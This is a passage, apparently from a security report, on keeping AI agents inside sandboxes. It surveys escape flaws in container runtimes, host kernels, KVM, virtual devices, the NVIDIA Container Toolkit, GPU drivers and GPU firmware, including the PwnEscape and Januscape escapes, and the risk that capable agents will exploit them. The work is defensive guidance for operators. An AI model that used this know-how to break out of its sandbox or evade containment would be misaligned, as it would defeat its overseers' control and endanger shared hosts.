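runc's developers fixed a mistake of this kind in January 2024. The runtime left a reference to a host directory open when it started a container, so a malicious image could reach the host's files and from there take over the host. The flaw's number in CVE, the standard catalogue of published vulnerabilities, is CVE-2024-21626, and version 1.1.12 closed it. In November 2025 the developers fixed three more (CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881). An attacker who controlled a container's image or the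 way it mounted files could interfere with the set-up and gain access to the host kernel's control files. The consequences ranged from a crash of the host to an escape. The fixes came in versions 1.2.8 and 1.3.3.

All four flaws mattered most to operators who started containers from images or settings they didn't trust. An operator who built the image and only let the agent run commands inside the container was much less exposed. But coding agents often build and start containers themselves, and an assessor should find out whether they do so with the host's runtime or inside a VM. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) found that language models could exploit weaknesses deliberately added to container sandboxes, so an operator shouldn't count on an agent overlooking a known flaw or a configuration mistake.

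### The kernel that containers share

An up-to-date runtime doesn't help when the flaw is in the host kernel. One such flaw, CVE-2026-80521, let the kernel keep using memory it had already released (a use-after-free) when it cleaned up unused Unix-domain sockets. *Ubuntu Container Escape Vulnerability Gets Public Exploit Before Kernel Patch Arrives* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that an unprivileged process in a standard container could exploit this to become root on the host. Blocking these sockets with a stricter seccomp filter would be awkward, because so many ordinary programs need them to exchange data with other programs on the same machine.

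The Linux developers fixed the flaw upstream on 6 August, and anyone could read the fix from then on. Nearly seven weeks later, on 22 September, the security firm DepthFirst published a working exploit for Ubuntu 26.04. The next day, Ubuntu still listed versions 24.04 and 26.04 as vulnerable.

A flaw in the host kernel's IPv6 code became public in June. Working exploit code was available before the flaw had a CVE number or a coordinated fix for Red Hat's kernel. AlmaLinux (2026), which makes a free distribution compatible with Red Hat's, adapted the upstream fix itself rather than wait. The University of Wisconsin–Madison lists the flaw as a container escape and dates it to kernel version 6.0.

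gVisor should have blocked both routes, since it handles Unix sockets and IPv6 in its own code unless the operator configures it to use the host's. That is an inference from its design, not a test result.

The number of kernel flaws makes it hard to pick out the ones that matter to a sandbox. In a late July message to an Openwall (2026) mailing list, an engineer at the Linux vendor CIQ counted 481 kernel CVEs published so far that month. The engineer considered the standard severity scores a poor guide to which ones mattered, and gave the example of Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), which scored 7.8 out of 10. Attackers have used Copy Fail, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker*. An operator who patched only flaws rated critical, usually 9 or above, would have left it open.

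### Virtual devices and their libraries

A VM puts the guest kernel between the agent and most of that host code, but it also adds virtual devices. The best-known flaw in a virtual device is VENOM (CVE-2015-3456), a buffer overflow in QEMU's virtual floppy disk controller. An attacker with enough privileges in the guest could crash the QEMU process or run code in it, even if the operator had never given the VM a floppy disk. The faulty code dated from 2004, and QEMU's developers fixed it in May 2015. On a well-run host the QEMU process has few privileges, so the attacker would still need another flaw to control the whole machine.

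Virtual devices also bring in libraries that an operator may not know about. One of them, libslirp, provides the network connection for many QEMU guests. According to Trail of Bits, Debian 12 still shipped a version of libslirp with a published flaw, CVE-2026-9539, in the summer of 2026. An assessor who checks only the QEMU and kernel versions would miss this flaw.

### KVM and Januscape

A flaw in KVM is more serious than one in QEMU because KVM is part of the host kernel. Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), made public in July 2026, was a KVM flaw. KVM tracks which host memory corresponds to each guest's memory. Current processors do most of this translation in hardware, but when a guest runs its own VMs (nested virtualisation), KVM falls back on an older software method. When KVM reused a record under that method, it checked the record's address but not its type, so it sometimes picked the wrong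 one, causing a use-after-free in the host kernel. A one-line fix makes KVM check both, according to The Hacker News (2026).

An attacker needed root in the guest and a host that allowed nested virtualisation. Anyone who rents a VM normally has root, and an assessor should assume that a capable agent will get it. The public demonstration crashed the host and every VM on it. Hyunwoo Kim, who found the flaw, also described an unpublished exploit that ran code as root on the host. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports that Google paid Kim $250,000, the highest reward in its programme for KVM flaws and the amount it offers for a full escape. The payment is fairly good evidence that the exploit works.

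Vendors disagreed about how many hosts were at risk. Lukoshko (2026), in *Januscape and Bad Epoll*, wrote for AlmaLinux that the flaw affected nearly all cloud hosts. Arnold (2026), in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, wrote for Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, that guests could not attack a host that did not allow nesting. Arnold's account fits the cause of the flaw better, and an operator can check in seconds whether a host allows nesting.

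Some hosts that ran no VMs needed the fix too. Red Hat's distribution and its relatives let any local user open KVM's device file by default, so an ordinary user could exploit Januscape to become root. Ubuntu restricts the file to root and one group. Arnold considered unprivileged containers safe from Januscape but not privileged ones, which may be able to start VMs.

Januscape was one of several KVM flaws in 2026. In May the Linux developers fixed another use-after-free in the same older code (CVE-2026-46113). In June Kim published ITScape (CVE-2026-46316), the first public escape from KVM on Arm processors. ITScape exploited a timing error in the virtual interrupt controller, which the proof of Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine also does not yet cover. A later flaw, Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561), again let root in a guest become root on the host, according to TuxCare, which sells patches for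 Linux systems.

These discoveries weaken the argument that KVM is safe because it has survived so long. The faulty Januscape code entered Linux in August 2010 and remained there for almost 16 years, even though Google had been offering rewards for KVM escapes since 2024. AI tools may remove many more old flaws, but nobody knows how many remain.

After testing an AI model, Trail of Bits concluded that operators can no longer assume an ordinary VM will contain a capable agent, although the model did not escape Firecracker. A public contest that summer tested Firecracker further.

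### The Vercel Sandbox challenge

Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, sells sandboxes for code that agents write. In August 2026 it offered up to $1 million to researchers who could break out of them. Vercel (2026) argued that attackers would test the sandboxes sooner or later, and said it preferred that the testing happen on its own schedule.

Each Vercel sandbox is a Firecracker microVM on a physical server rented from Amazon. The customer's code runs in a container inside the microVM. Vercel relies only on the microVM for security. It assumes an attacker already has full control of the guest kernel, so an escape from the container into the guest earned no reward. A firewall on the host, outside the agent's reach, checks outgoing connections against the customer's rules. It can also add passwords and keys to requests as they leave, so these credentials never enter the sandbox.

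Researchers could win by breaking either boundary. They could reach the host or another customer's sandbox, or crash another customer's sandbox from their own. They could also stay inside the microVM and get past the firewall, for example by sending data to a forbidden destination. The contest ran from 18 August to 1 September on HackerOne, a platform for such programmes, and Vercel paid by severity:

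| Severity | Reward per report |
|---|---|
| Critical | $25,000 to $50,000 |
| High | $10,000 to $25,000 |
| Medium | $5,000 to $10,000 |
| Low | $1,000 to $5,000 |

Vercel offered the maximum for a flaw that let an attacker read or change another customer's data. It required a live demonstration and paid nothing for flaws found only by analysing code. This kept out speculative reports, but a real flaw could go unreported if nobody managed to demonstrate it within two weeks. Few products get an outside audit with this many potential participants and this much money at stake. Before the contest, Vercel's chief technology officer also let an open-weight model without safeguards attack a sandbox, and the model did not escape.

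Paulos Yibelo, of the security firm pwn.ai, found a way through Vercel's sandbox. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, confirmed the discovery on 3 October and called it a flaw in KVM. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) repeats a press report that Yibelo received $50,000, the most the rules allowed for one report.

Details published in mid-October showed that the flaw, PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999), is in the host kernel's IPv4 networking code rather than in KVM (AlmaLinux, *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)*, 2026). When a guest sends a packet, it can leave the host to fill in the checksum, a short number used to detect damage to the packet. The guest marks where the checksum belongs. The host used that position without checking it against the packet's IPv4 header, so a hostile guest could make the host corrupt a header it had already read.

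The flaw came from two changes to Linux, in 2008 and 2010, and had been in the kernel for about 18 years. Firecracker's small size didn't protect against it, because Firecracker passes packets to the host kernel, which does the networking. pwn.ai said it found no misconfiguration in Vercel's sandbox, which it described as hardened beyond the industry's usual standards.

On Vercel's production servers, Yibelo used PwnEscape only to show that a guest could read host memory. Each packet returned about 32 bytes, and the guest could keep reading for as long as it kept sending packets. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that Yibelo crashed a host and took control of one only on their own machines, set up to match Vercel's. Yibelo said explicitly that the takeover was a laboratory result, not a claim about any company's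 production systems.

Vercel said that no report in the contest showed anyone reading a customer's files, secrets or application data. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that such access was impossible. Kernel memory can hold data from any program on the machine, and laboratory machines that closely match production are good evidence about production. In November iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reported a further demonstration against Firecracker. An assessor should treat PwnEscape as a working escape on unpatched hosts, even though nobody has reported its use in a real attack.

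The kernel's maintainers rated the vulnerability's severity 9.3 out of 10. They classed the attack as local because the attacker must already be running code in a guest. That requirement reassures most companies, but every AI sandbox meets it because it runs untrusted code in a guest.

Michael Tsirkin of Red Hat wrote the first fix, which checks at five places in the networking code that the checksum position does not fall inside the IPv4 header. Tsirkin called this "a defence in depth measure" and noted that a fuller check, where packets enter the kernel, was still outstanding. That check would reject bad information before any other code used it. The existing five protect only the places where Tsirkin put them, so an operator who installed the October patch should watch for later ones.

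Yibelo used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the main reasoning engine for the research, and directed and checked its work. Human reviewers had missed the flaw for 18 years. The discovery suggests that old, heavily used code still contains flaws that a skilled person with such a model can find, though it doesn't show that the model could have found this one alone.

### What an operator can change

None of the measures open to an operator would have stopped all of these flaws.

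| Measure | Would have stopped | Would not have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer virtual devices | VENOM and the libslirp flaw | Januscape; PwnEscape, unless the VM had no network card |
| No nested virtualisation | Januscape, when the attack came from a guest | PwnEscape, VENOM |
| Minimal host kernel | Copy Fail and other flaws in optional modules | PwnEscape, the Unix-socket flaw |
| Dedicated machines | None, though fewer people would have been affected | All of them |
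| Fast patching | The Unix-socket exploit; Januscape, once it was public | PwnEscape, before its disclosure |

Moving from QEMU to Firecracker removes most of the virtual devices at once but reduces compatibility. The computer-worm experiment, for instance, needed QEMU for its GPUs and Windows guests. Operators who need QEMU can build a version with only the devices they use. If an agent only has to return files, they can also leave out the network card and pass the files through another channel. The agent then can't install packages or look anything up, but it also can't send packets to the host's IPv4 code, and the operator has one fewer egress path to guard.

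Switching off nested virtualisation has little downside if no agent needs it, though the operator has to stop the host's VMs to change the setting. Arnold warned that it could disrupt legitimate work. Agents that test software in phone emulators or other VMs would lose that ability or run much more slowly.

A minimal host leaves out kernel code that the sandbox doesn't need. This would have prevented many of the 2026 flaws, because they were in optional modules. Copy Fail was in a module that gives programs access to the kernel's encryption functions, and Dirty Frag involved the modules esp4, esp6 and rxrpc. Operators can often block such modules through configuration, without building their own kernel, but they first have to find out what depends on them. For example, esp4 and esp6 carry traffic for a common type of virtual private network. Most servers also need IPv4, though a host with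 no network connection could leave it out.

Dedicated machines give each customer, or each high-risk agent, its own physical server. The operator pays for capacity that often sits idle. Dedicated machines don't prevent escapes, but an agent that crashes the host or reads its memory harms nobody else, and the same is largely true of an agent that exploits leaks through the processor, such as VMScape. This protection helps a cloud company more than an AI developer, whose main worry is often what the agent can reach over the network after an escape. Developers who use dedicated machines should therefore keep credentials off the host and run the firewall on a separate machine, because in a design like Vercel's, an attacker who took over the host would also control the firewall.

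Fast patching would have helped most against flaws that were already public, and its value depends heavily on the distribution. Stable Linux versions that fixed Januscape came out on 4 July, two days before the public disclosure. University of Wisconsin–Madison lists the same versions as safe from the IPv6 flaw, so an operator who installed one immediately closed both. Debian had patched its newer releases by 5 July, but not Debian 12, and on 11 July every Ubuntu release still lacked a Januscape fix. Trail of Bits now considers a rapidly updated distribution a requirement for running capable agents, and regards older releases that lag behind upstream as vulnerable by default.

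Canonical delays kernel updates to test them on more than 2,000 certified servers and devices, because a faulty kernel can bring down many machines at once, according to Ubuntu's *Fixes available in -proposed pocket for CVE-2026-98432*. That post concerned a flaw, rated 9.8, in how Linux sets up TCP connections. Debian and other distributions had fixed it weeks earlier, and users complained about the wait, as Sneddon (2026) reports in *Ubuntu users slam Canonical over late Linux TCP bug fix*. Canonical now lets operators install such fixes before it finishes testing, if they run their own tests. This is probably the better choice for a fleet of sandboxes that the operator can rebuild from scratch, since a bad update would cause some downtime, but a late one may let code escape the sandbox.

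A new kernel normally also requires a reboot, which interrupts every agent on the host. Live patching changes the kernel while it runs, but the operator has to wait for a vendor to prepare the patch. On 16 October, the day after The Hacker News described PwnEscape, AlmaLinux had patched kernels only in its testing repository. Until the production version arrived, an operator who wouldn't run a test kernel could protect the host only by removing untrusted guests' network cards or not running those guests.

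## Checking the GPU driver and its container tools

PwnEscape reached the host kernel through a virtual network card, which most sandboxes have. A GPU gives sandboxed code another route into that kernel. On most AI servers, this route is through NVIDIA's driver, which the company maintains outside the main Linux source tree.

### From a CUDA program to the GPU

Most GPU programs for AI use CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. To multiply two large matrices, a program normally calls cuBLAS, NVIDIA's linear algebra library. cuBLAS then calls libcuda, the user-space part of the driver, which prepares machine code for the GPU model and allocates the memory that code will use. NVIDIA distributes both libraries only as binaries.

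These closed libraries have limited importance for containment because they run inside the sandbox with the same rights as the agent's own program. The agent can replace them or send requests to the kernel without them, so an assessor should assume that the host will receive requests that NVIDIA's libraries would never send.

libcuda reaches the kernel through device files, special files that Linux programs open to use a piece of hardware. It sends its requests with a system call named ioctl, which carries a request code and usually the address of a block of data. One kernel module, nvidia.ko, allocates GPU memory and creates command queues, and passes much of this work on to the GSP. Another, nvidia-uvm.ko, manages memory that the CPU and GPU share.

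Once a queue exists, libcuda writes commands straight into it and the GPU fetches them by DMA. The kernel doesn't inspect each command. It relies on tables set up beforehand, which the GPU uses to limit what memory a program's commands may touch. A monitor on the host can record the set-up requests, but they contain very little information about the computation.

According to Quarkslab, a French security company, the first open version of NVIDIA's kernel modules came out in 2022, and NVIDIA has officially recommended it since 2024 for both consumer and server hardware. Because the code is open, outsiders can audit it. Quarkslab found two flaws in it that together let an unprivileged process read and write kernel memory.

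### Why container filters don't cover the driver

A container that uses a GPU needs access to the driver's device files, and most of the requests those files accept are open to unprivileged users. The usual container restrictions do little to limit these requests. Linux has no namespace that gives each container its own view of the GPU driver, and control groups can allow or block access to a device file but can't restrict which of its functions a container uses.

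A seccomp filter can't do much better, because it can check a system call's number and the plain values passed with it but can't follow an address to read the data stored there. NVIDIA's driver handles many operations under a few request codes, and the data at that address specifies which operation to perform. The filter may therefore be unable to distinguish a routine request from a hostile one. Blocking ioctl altogether would stop the GPU from working.

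An operator may therefore limit a container to a few dozen harmless system calls and still leave it able to send almost anything to a large privileged driver. An assessor can learn little about a sandbox's security from its seccomp policy without knowing whether the container has a GPU.

### Three flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit

Each container needs the device files and matching libraries, which the NVIDIA Container Toolkit supplies on most NVIDIA servers. The toolkit runs as root on the host while a container is starting and, like runc, has to handle files and settings from the container's image. Between September 2024 and July 2025, NVIDIA fixed three serious flaws in it.

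NVIDIA released version 1.16.2 of its Container Toolkit in September 2024 to fix CVE-2024-0132, a vulnerability rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity. The toolkit had a time-of-check to time-of-use error: it checked something in the container and used it a moment later, and a malicious image could change it in between. An attacker who got a host to run such an image could access the host's files and take over the machine.

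The fix was incomplete, and a similar attack still worked. NVIDIA listed the remaining flaw as CVE-2025-23359 and fixed it in version 1.17.4 in February 2025. An operator who installed the September version the day it came out was still open to attack for more than four months, even if their vulnerability scanner listed the host as safe.

CVE-2025-23266, also rated 9.0, had a different cause. Wiz, the cloud security company that found the flaw, explains in *NVIDIAScape* that a privileged helper program on the host accepted settings from the container's image that it should have ignored. As before, an attacker who could get a host to run an image of their choosing could become root on it. The flaw affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7, and version 1.17.8 fixed it. The GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on Kubernetes clusters, also needed an update. Administrators who couldn't upgrade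 immediately could turn off the optional feature that contained the flaw.

Wiz demonstrated this flaw at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025 and earned $30,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*. NVIDIA published its bulletin two months later. Google paid more than eight times as much for Januscape. The difference is consistent with the toolkit being much easier to break than KVM, though rewards also depend partly on the sponsor's budget.

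Wiz estimated that the flaw affected thousands of organisations. It didn't explain how it reached that number, and it sells a product that finds vulnerable machines, so the estimate is only a rough guide. According to Wiz, the danger was greatest for cloud services that let customers run their own containers on shared GPU servers, where one customer could have taken over the host and read the others' data and models. Wiz had already used similar escapes to reach sensitive customer data at the hosting companies Replicate and DigitalOcean.

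None of the three flaws was a memory error, so a memory-safe language would not have prevented them. An assessor can't rely on a version number alone. The September 2024 version seemed to be the right one until somebody tested the fix and found it incomplete, so it makes sense to ask who has tried the original attack against the patched toolkit. The driver and the toolkit are separate packages, so an operator who keeps the driver up to date may still be running an old toolkit.

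Wiz warned operators against giving a host lower priority for patching just because it has no internet connection, since the malicious code arrives inside the image. As with the runc flaws, operators were most exposed if they let an agent build images and start them with the host's toolkit.

If a container runs inside a VM with its own GPU, the toolkit runs in the guest, so an escape of this kind reaches only the guest kernel. Wiz recommends at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualisation, around any container that runs untrusted code.

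### NVIDIA's driver bulletins for 2025 and 2026

Patching the container toolkit doesn't stop programs in the container from sending requests to the GPU driver. NVIDIA discloses new driver flaws several times a year, and many of its bulletins also cover vGPU, its software for sharing one GPU among several VMs. vGPU's Virtual GPU Manager runs on the host and handles requests from the guest VMs, so a flaw in it can let a guest attack the host.

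The mid-2025 figures below come from Dell's *DSA-2025-241* (2025), and the October figures come from a copy of NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025). The January 2026 figures come from eSecurity Planet's *Nvidia GPU Driver Flaws Enable Privilege Escalation Across Platforms*, the May figures from TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*, and the September figures from ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026).

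| Date | Flaws reported | Most relevant to a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 7 in the drivers for Dell's client machines | Dell rated the overall impact high |
| October 2025 | 6 | A malicious guest could attack the Virtual GPU Manager, possibly running code in it |
| January 2026 | Several, including 2 that matter here | An integer overflow in the Linux kernel module, rated 7.8; a vGPU flaw that could let a guest compromise the hypervisor |
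| May 2026 | 14, most of them high severity | A use-after-free in the Linux driver, rated 8.8 |
| 30 September 2026 | 5 of high severity | Most allow code execution and privilege escalation |

In numerical order, the five September flaws that ThreatRoundup lists are CVE-2026-47496, CVE-2026-47501, CVE-2026-47503, CVE-2026-47591 and CVE-2026-47597.

The counts are approximate. Dell lists the flaws that affect its own products, and Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) counts 15 flaws for May where TechRadar has 14. The table also leaves some out. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-23283* describes another vGPU flaw from 2025 and warns that one compromised hypervisor could affect several customers. GCVE (2024), a public vulnerability database, records an earlier vGPU flaw that could let unprivileged users carry out privileged operations on the host.

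The severity of the May flaws depends largely on who can already run code on the machine. Cybersecurity Help rated all 15 flaws low and noted that an attacker needs local access. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computers among research institutions, rated the same update high and singled out the Linux driver flaws. OSG's members let many researchers run their own programs on shared machines, so they routinely grant local access. An operator of AI sandboxes is in the same position and should use the higher rating.

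Some operators aren't sure the flaws concern them. In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a company that maintains GPU servers on a financial customer's closed network asked whether it had to patch the flaw rated 8.8, since an attacker would need local access. Waiting might be defensible for servers that run only the customer's own trusted software, but not for a server that runs an agent's code, because a closed network doesn't protect the kernel beneath the agent.

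That flaw also shows that virtualisation doesn't always remove reliance on the host's driver. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* lists the ordinary Linux driver, the vGPU driver inside the guest and the Virtual GPU Manager on the host as affected, so an operator using vGPU had to update both the guest and the host.

To update the GPU driver, an operator has to stop every GPU job on the host, because Linux can't replace a kernel module while programs are using it. Some of those jobs may be training runs that have been going for weeks, so operators who expect to patch several times a year need jobs that save their progress and restart cleanly.

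No attacks had been reported when NVIDIA fixed the October 2025 flaws, according to heise's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed*. Until late 2026, an operator might reasonably have treated driver flaws as a mostly theoretical risk.

### The breach at NHN Cloud

NHN Cloud, one of South Korea's largest cloud providers, runs the country's National AI Data Center in Gwangju. According to *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026), the centre opened in October 2023 and serves about 200 institutions and commercial customers. On 6 December 2026 the company published a notice saying attackers had broken in through vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU drivers.

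NHN Cloud confirmed that the attacker used a flaw in certain NVIDIA drivers to break into a container, and that the first attempt came at about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November. It also confirmed that investigators later found malware on hypervisors, and that some customers' VMs on those hypervisors had communicated with outside servers. According to Faisal, the company acknowledged that the attack had exposed the content of services running on those VMs, but it had not confirmed any leak of personal data.

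The notice omits most of what another operator would want to know. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach*, which compares two press accounts of the notice, found no CVE number, no driver version and no statement of what privileges the attacker needed. Nothing connects the breach to the Container Toolkit. ThreatRoundup names the five September flaws as recent examples but says it is unknown whether the attacker used any of them. The attacker could instead have used an older flaw on an unpatched host, or one that NVIDIA didn't yet know about. Only an attack through one of the September flaws or an older one would point to a failure to patch.

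It's also unclear how the attacker got from the container to the hypervisors. A flaw in a driver that runs in the host kernel could have given them direct control of the host. But ThreatRoundup reports that NHN Cloud disabled the API of a compromised management tool and revoked privileges it believed had leaked. The attacker may therefore have stolen an administrator's credentials and reached the hypervisors through the company's own tools, without breaking the isolation between VMs.

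Two days after the notice, a related company that runs a digital wallet, NHN Payco, announced that attackers had taken personal information on about 5.7 million users and 360,000 merchants, according to The Korea Times' *Personal info of some 5.7 mil. digital wallet service users breached* (2026). The data left Payco's servers on the afternoon of 5 December. Some of it was encrypted, and Payco said that the attackers hadn't obtained the keys, but birth dates and nationalities were not encrypted.

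Payco blamed the leak on an attack against its infrastructure provider, which it didn't name. 김 (2026), in *NHN클라우드 해킹에 간편결제 '페이코'도 털렸다, 악성 프로그램 공격에 570만 명 개인정보 유출*, notes that this attack began on the same date as the one on NHN Cloud. Yonhap's report by 이 (2026), *NHN페이코 해킹에 개인정보 570만건 유출…"결제정보는 미포함"(종합)*, attributes the leak to the NHN Cloud breach. In Payco's account, the attacker exploited a software flaw to gain administrator rights, then installed malware in the area used to manage servers. That fits the theory that a management tool was compromised, but doesn't prove it.

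If Yonhap is right, a flaw in a GPU driver led to the theft of a payment company's data more than six days after the attacker's first attempt. A digital wallet has no obvious need for the GPU servers where the attack began. An operator can limit this kind of spread by giving GPU servers their own administrator accounts and management network, so that taking over one of them doesn't give an attacker control of everything else.

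NHN Cloud may later publish a fuller account that changes this one, but it has already confirmed enough to show that attackers use GPU driver flaws against cloud companies. An assessor who finds an out-of-date driver on a shared GPU host should treat it as seriously as an out-of-date kernel.

### Ways to give a sandbox a GPU

Operators can provide a GPU in several ways, and these differ mainly in whose driver has to withstand the agent's requests.

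| Method | Driver that receives the agent's requests | What must work to protect the host |
|---|---|---|
| Shared container | The host's | The host's driver and kernel, and the GPU's firmware |
| Container with a hardware partition | The host's | The same; the partition protects other GPU jobs, not the host |
| gVisor | The host's, after gVisor has checked the request | gVisor, the driver functions it allows, and the firmware |
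| vGPU | The guest's, then the Virtual GPU Manager on the host | The hypervisor, the Manager, the host's driver and the firmware |
| Passthrough | The guest's | The hypervisor, the IOMMU and the firmware |
| No GPU in the sandbox | None | The rest of the sandbox, and any service it can ask to use a GPU |

In a shared container, the agent's requests go straight to the host's driver. This is the cheapest arrangement and gives nearly full GPU speed. It is a poor choice for a capable agent, because the agent could take over the host by exploiting a single driver flaw.

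NVIDIA's form of hardware partitioning, Multi-Instance GPU, divides some data-centre GPUs into as many as seven parts, each with its own processing units and share of memory. This stops one job from slowing down another and makes it harder for jobs to read each other's data on the GPU. But containers on different partitions still share one host kernel and one driver, so an agent that exploits the driver gains control of the host and every partition. Partitioning makes more sense in combination with vGPU, where each VM gets its own partition.

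gVisor's filter for GPU calls works where seccomp can't. Because gVisor's substitute kernel receives the call first, it can read the data block, look up the operation in a list of those it permits, and pass on a copy to the host's driver. It leaves out many functions that CUDA programs don't need. A flaw in a function that they do need remains within reach, and gVisor's own documentation tells operators to keep the NVIDIA driver up to date. This can be awkward. NVIDIA changes the format of its requests from one version to the next, and gVisor supports only the driver versions that its developers have added. An operator may have to wait for a new gVisor before installing an urgent driver fix.

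With vGPU, the agent can take over its guest's driver without gaining anything on the host. Its requests still have to get past the Virtual GPU Manager, privileged software with a history of flaws. vGPU still seems better than a shared container, because the agent also faces a hypervisor and can't make system calls to the host kernel. It is harder to say whether vGPU is better than gVisor. gVisor is open source and written in a memory-safe language, while NVIDIA keeps much of the Manager closed, but the host's ordinary driver handles more of the agent's work under gVisor.

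Passthrough removes NVIDIA's driver from the host, so an agent that exploits a driver flaw gains control only of the guest kernel, which the assessor should already assume is compromised. It should also help against attacks like *GPUBreach*, which compromised the host through the driver's memory, because under passthrough that memory belongs to the guest. But the operator has to dedicate a whole GPU to each sandbox and make sure it is clean before the next sandbox gets it. Passthrough also gives the agent much more direct access to the GPU's firmware.

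Passthrough on a dedicated machine looks like the best of these options for an agent that needs to run its own CUDA code, provided someone has checked the IOMMU groups. It keeps the component with the longest list of recent flaws on the agent's side of the boundary.

If an agent needs a GPU only occasionally, its sandbox can send GPU jobs to a separate server that accepts a limited set of them, such as training a model of a known design on a given dataset. The server doesn't need most of the protections above if its operator supplies all the code it runs. But if it accepts arbitrary programs from the agent, it is itself a sandbox with a GPU and needs the same protections.

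### AMD, Google and Amazon accelerators

NVIDIA's driver has the longest public record of flaws partly because so many people use and examine it. AMD's is more open. Its kernel driver is part of Linux, and most of ROCm, AMD's equivalent of CUDA, is open source. Much of the kernel driver's enormous codebase is machine-generated descriptions of hardware registers, so an auditor would have to read considerably less than the whole codebase. AMD has also published the host driver that divides its Instinct data-centre GPUs among VMs, so outsiders can study a component comparable to NVIDIA's Virtual GPU Manager.

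AMD's open driver is easier to check, but a container with an AMD GPU still gets device files that lead to that large, privileged driver. Seccomp also has the same difficulty with the data behind each request, and AMD's firmware remains closed. An operator who chooses AMD should therefore still prefer passthrough for an agent's own code.

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are AI accelerators that customers mostly rent in the cloud. Customers typically get a VM with the chips attached and can have root in it, so a flaw in the VM's driver should affect only that VM. Customers depend on the cloud company for everything beneath the VM. Google distributes libtpu, the library programs use to run work on a TPU, as a binary. Amazon publishes the source code of its Trainium kernel driver, but that driver runs in the customer's VM, so outsiders can learn little from it about how Amazon protects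 the host.

gVisor can also forward calls to TPUs, which helps an operator who wants to run several containers in one TPU machine. For Trainium, it would be a mistake to count on the proof of Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine, which did not yet cover the management of PCI devices.

Far fewer flaws are public in the TPU and Trainium drivers than in NVIDIA's. The drivers may be simpler and better, which is plausible for chips with a narrower purpose. The count may also be low because few outsiders can buy the hardware and take it apart, and because a cloud company can fix its own hosts without publishing a bulletin. An operator who wants to run untrusted code on these chips should ask the provider who has attacked the host side and what they found.

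## Checking accelerator firmware and memory

Passthrough keeps NVIDIA's driver off the host but also lets an agent that has taken over its guest send the GPU almost any command. The host then depends on the IOMMU, the firmware running on several small processors inside the GPU, and the GPU's memory chips, which hold the agent's data alongside the tables that limit what the agent can reach. Researchers at the University of Toronto published three successful attacks on that memory between July 2025 and August 2026.

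### The processors inside a GPU

CUDA programs run on a GPU's arithmetic cores. NVIDIA also builds in small control processors, which start the chip, manage its power and enforce its security rules. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, studied those of the H100, a data-centre GPU of NVIDIA's Hopper generation. Three matter most for containment:

- The GSP, the management controller, communicates only with the kernel driver.
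- SEC2 is a security processor. In the H100's confidential-computing mode, it decrypts and verifies data arriving from the VM. User-space libraries can reach it as well as the kernel driver.
- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts before the GSP and checks the GSP's firmware.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes three privilege levels for code on Falcon, a type of control processor that NVIDIA puts in many of its GPUs. Code at the highest level can reach almost everything on the chip. On the Ampere generation, which came before Hopper, the GSP's main firmware runs one level lower.

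Each Falcon also has a DMA engine that can copy data to and from the host's main memory, and another unit on the chip controls those transfers. If a firmware flaw let an attacker get past that unit, only the IOMMU would limit the GPU's access to the host's memory.

### How the GPU checks its firmware

The host supplies much of this firmware at start-up, so the GPU has to check that nobody has altered it. On Ampere, code in read-only memory checks a loader, which then checks the GSP's main firmware. Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes a simpler process for Hopper and its successor, Blackwell:

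1. The FSP starts from read-only memory as soon as the GPU has power, independently of the host's CPU.
2. The driver sends the FSP a message with the location of a small first-stage program, its cryptographic fingerprint, a signature and a public key.
3. The FSP checks the signature and starts the first-stage program.
4. That program checks the GSP's main firmware and starts it.

An agent with root in a guest therefore can't simply replace the GSP's firmware with its own. But a signature only shows who released the code, which may still have flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2021-23201* (2021), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in one of the GPU's internal microcontrollers that let a privileged user exploit vulnerable firmware to produce further firmware that the GPU accepted as valid. Signature checks protect against this kind of flaw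 only if the GPU also refuses old signed but vulnerable versions, so an assessor should ask whether it does.

### What outsiders can inspect

Anyone can read the driver code that sends these start-up messages, and NVIDIA has published some of its attestation tools. But NVIDIA releases the firmware itself only as a binary, even where it has used SPARK, a programming language that supports formal proof.

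Gu and colleagues had to infer much of the H100's design. They added logging to the open drivers, intercepted calls to the closed libraries and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents. They could measure how many of the GPU's control registers its internal firewall blocked, but they couldn't settle some basic questions, such as which processor sets up confidential computing and handles attestation. An NVIDIA talk had attributed both jobs to the FSP, while the patents attributed them to SEC2.

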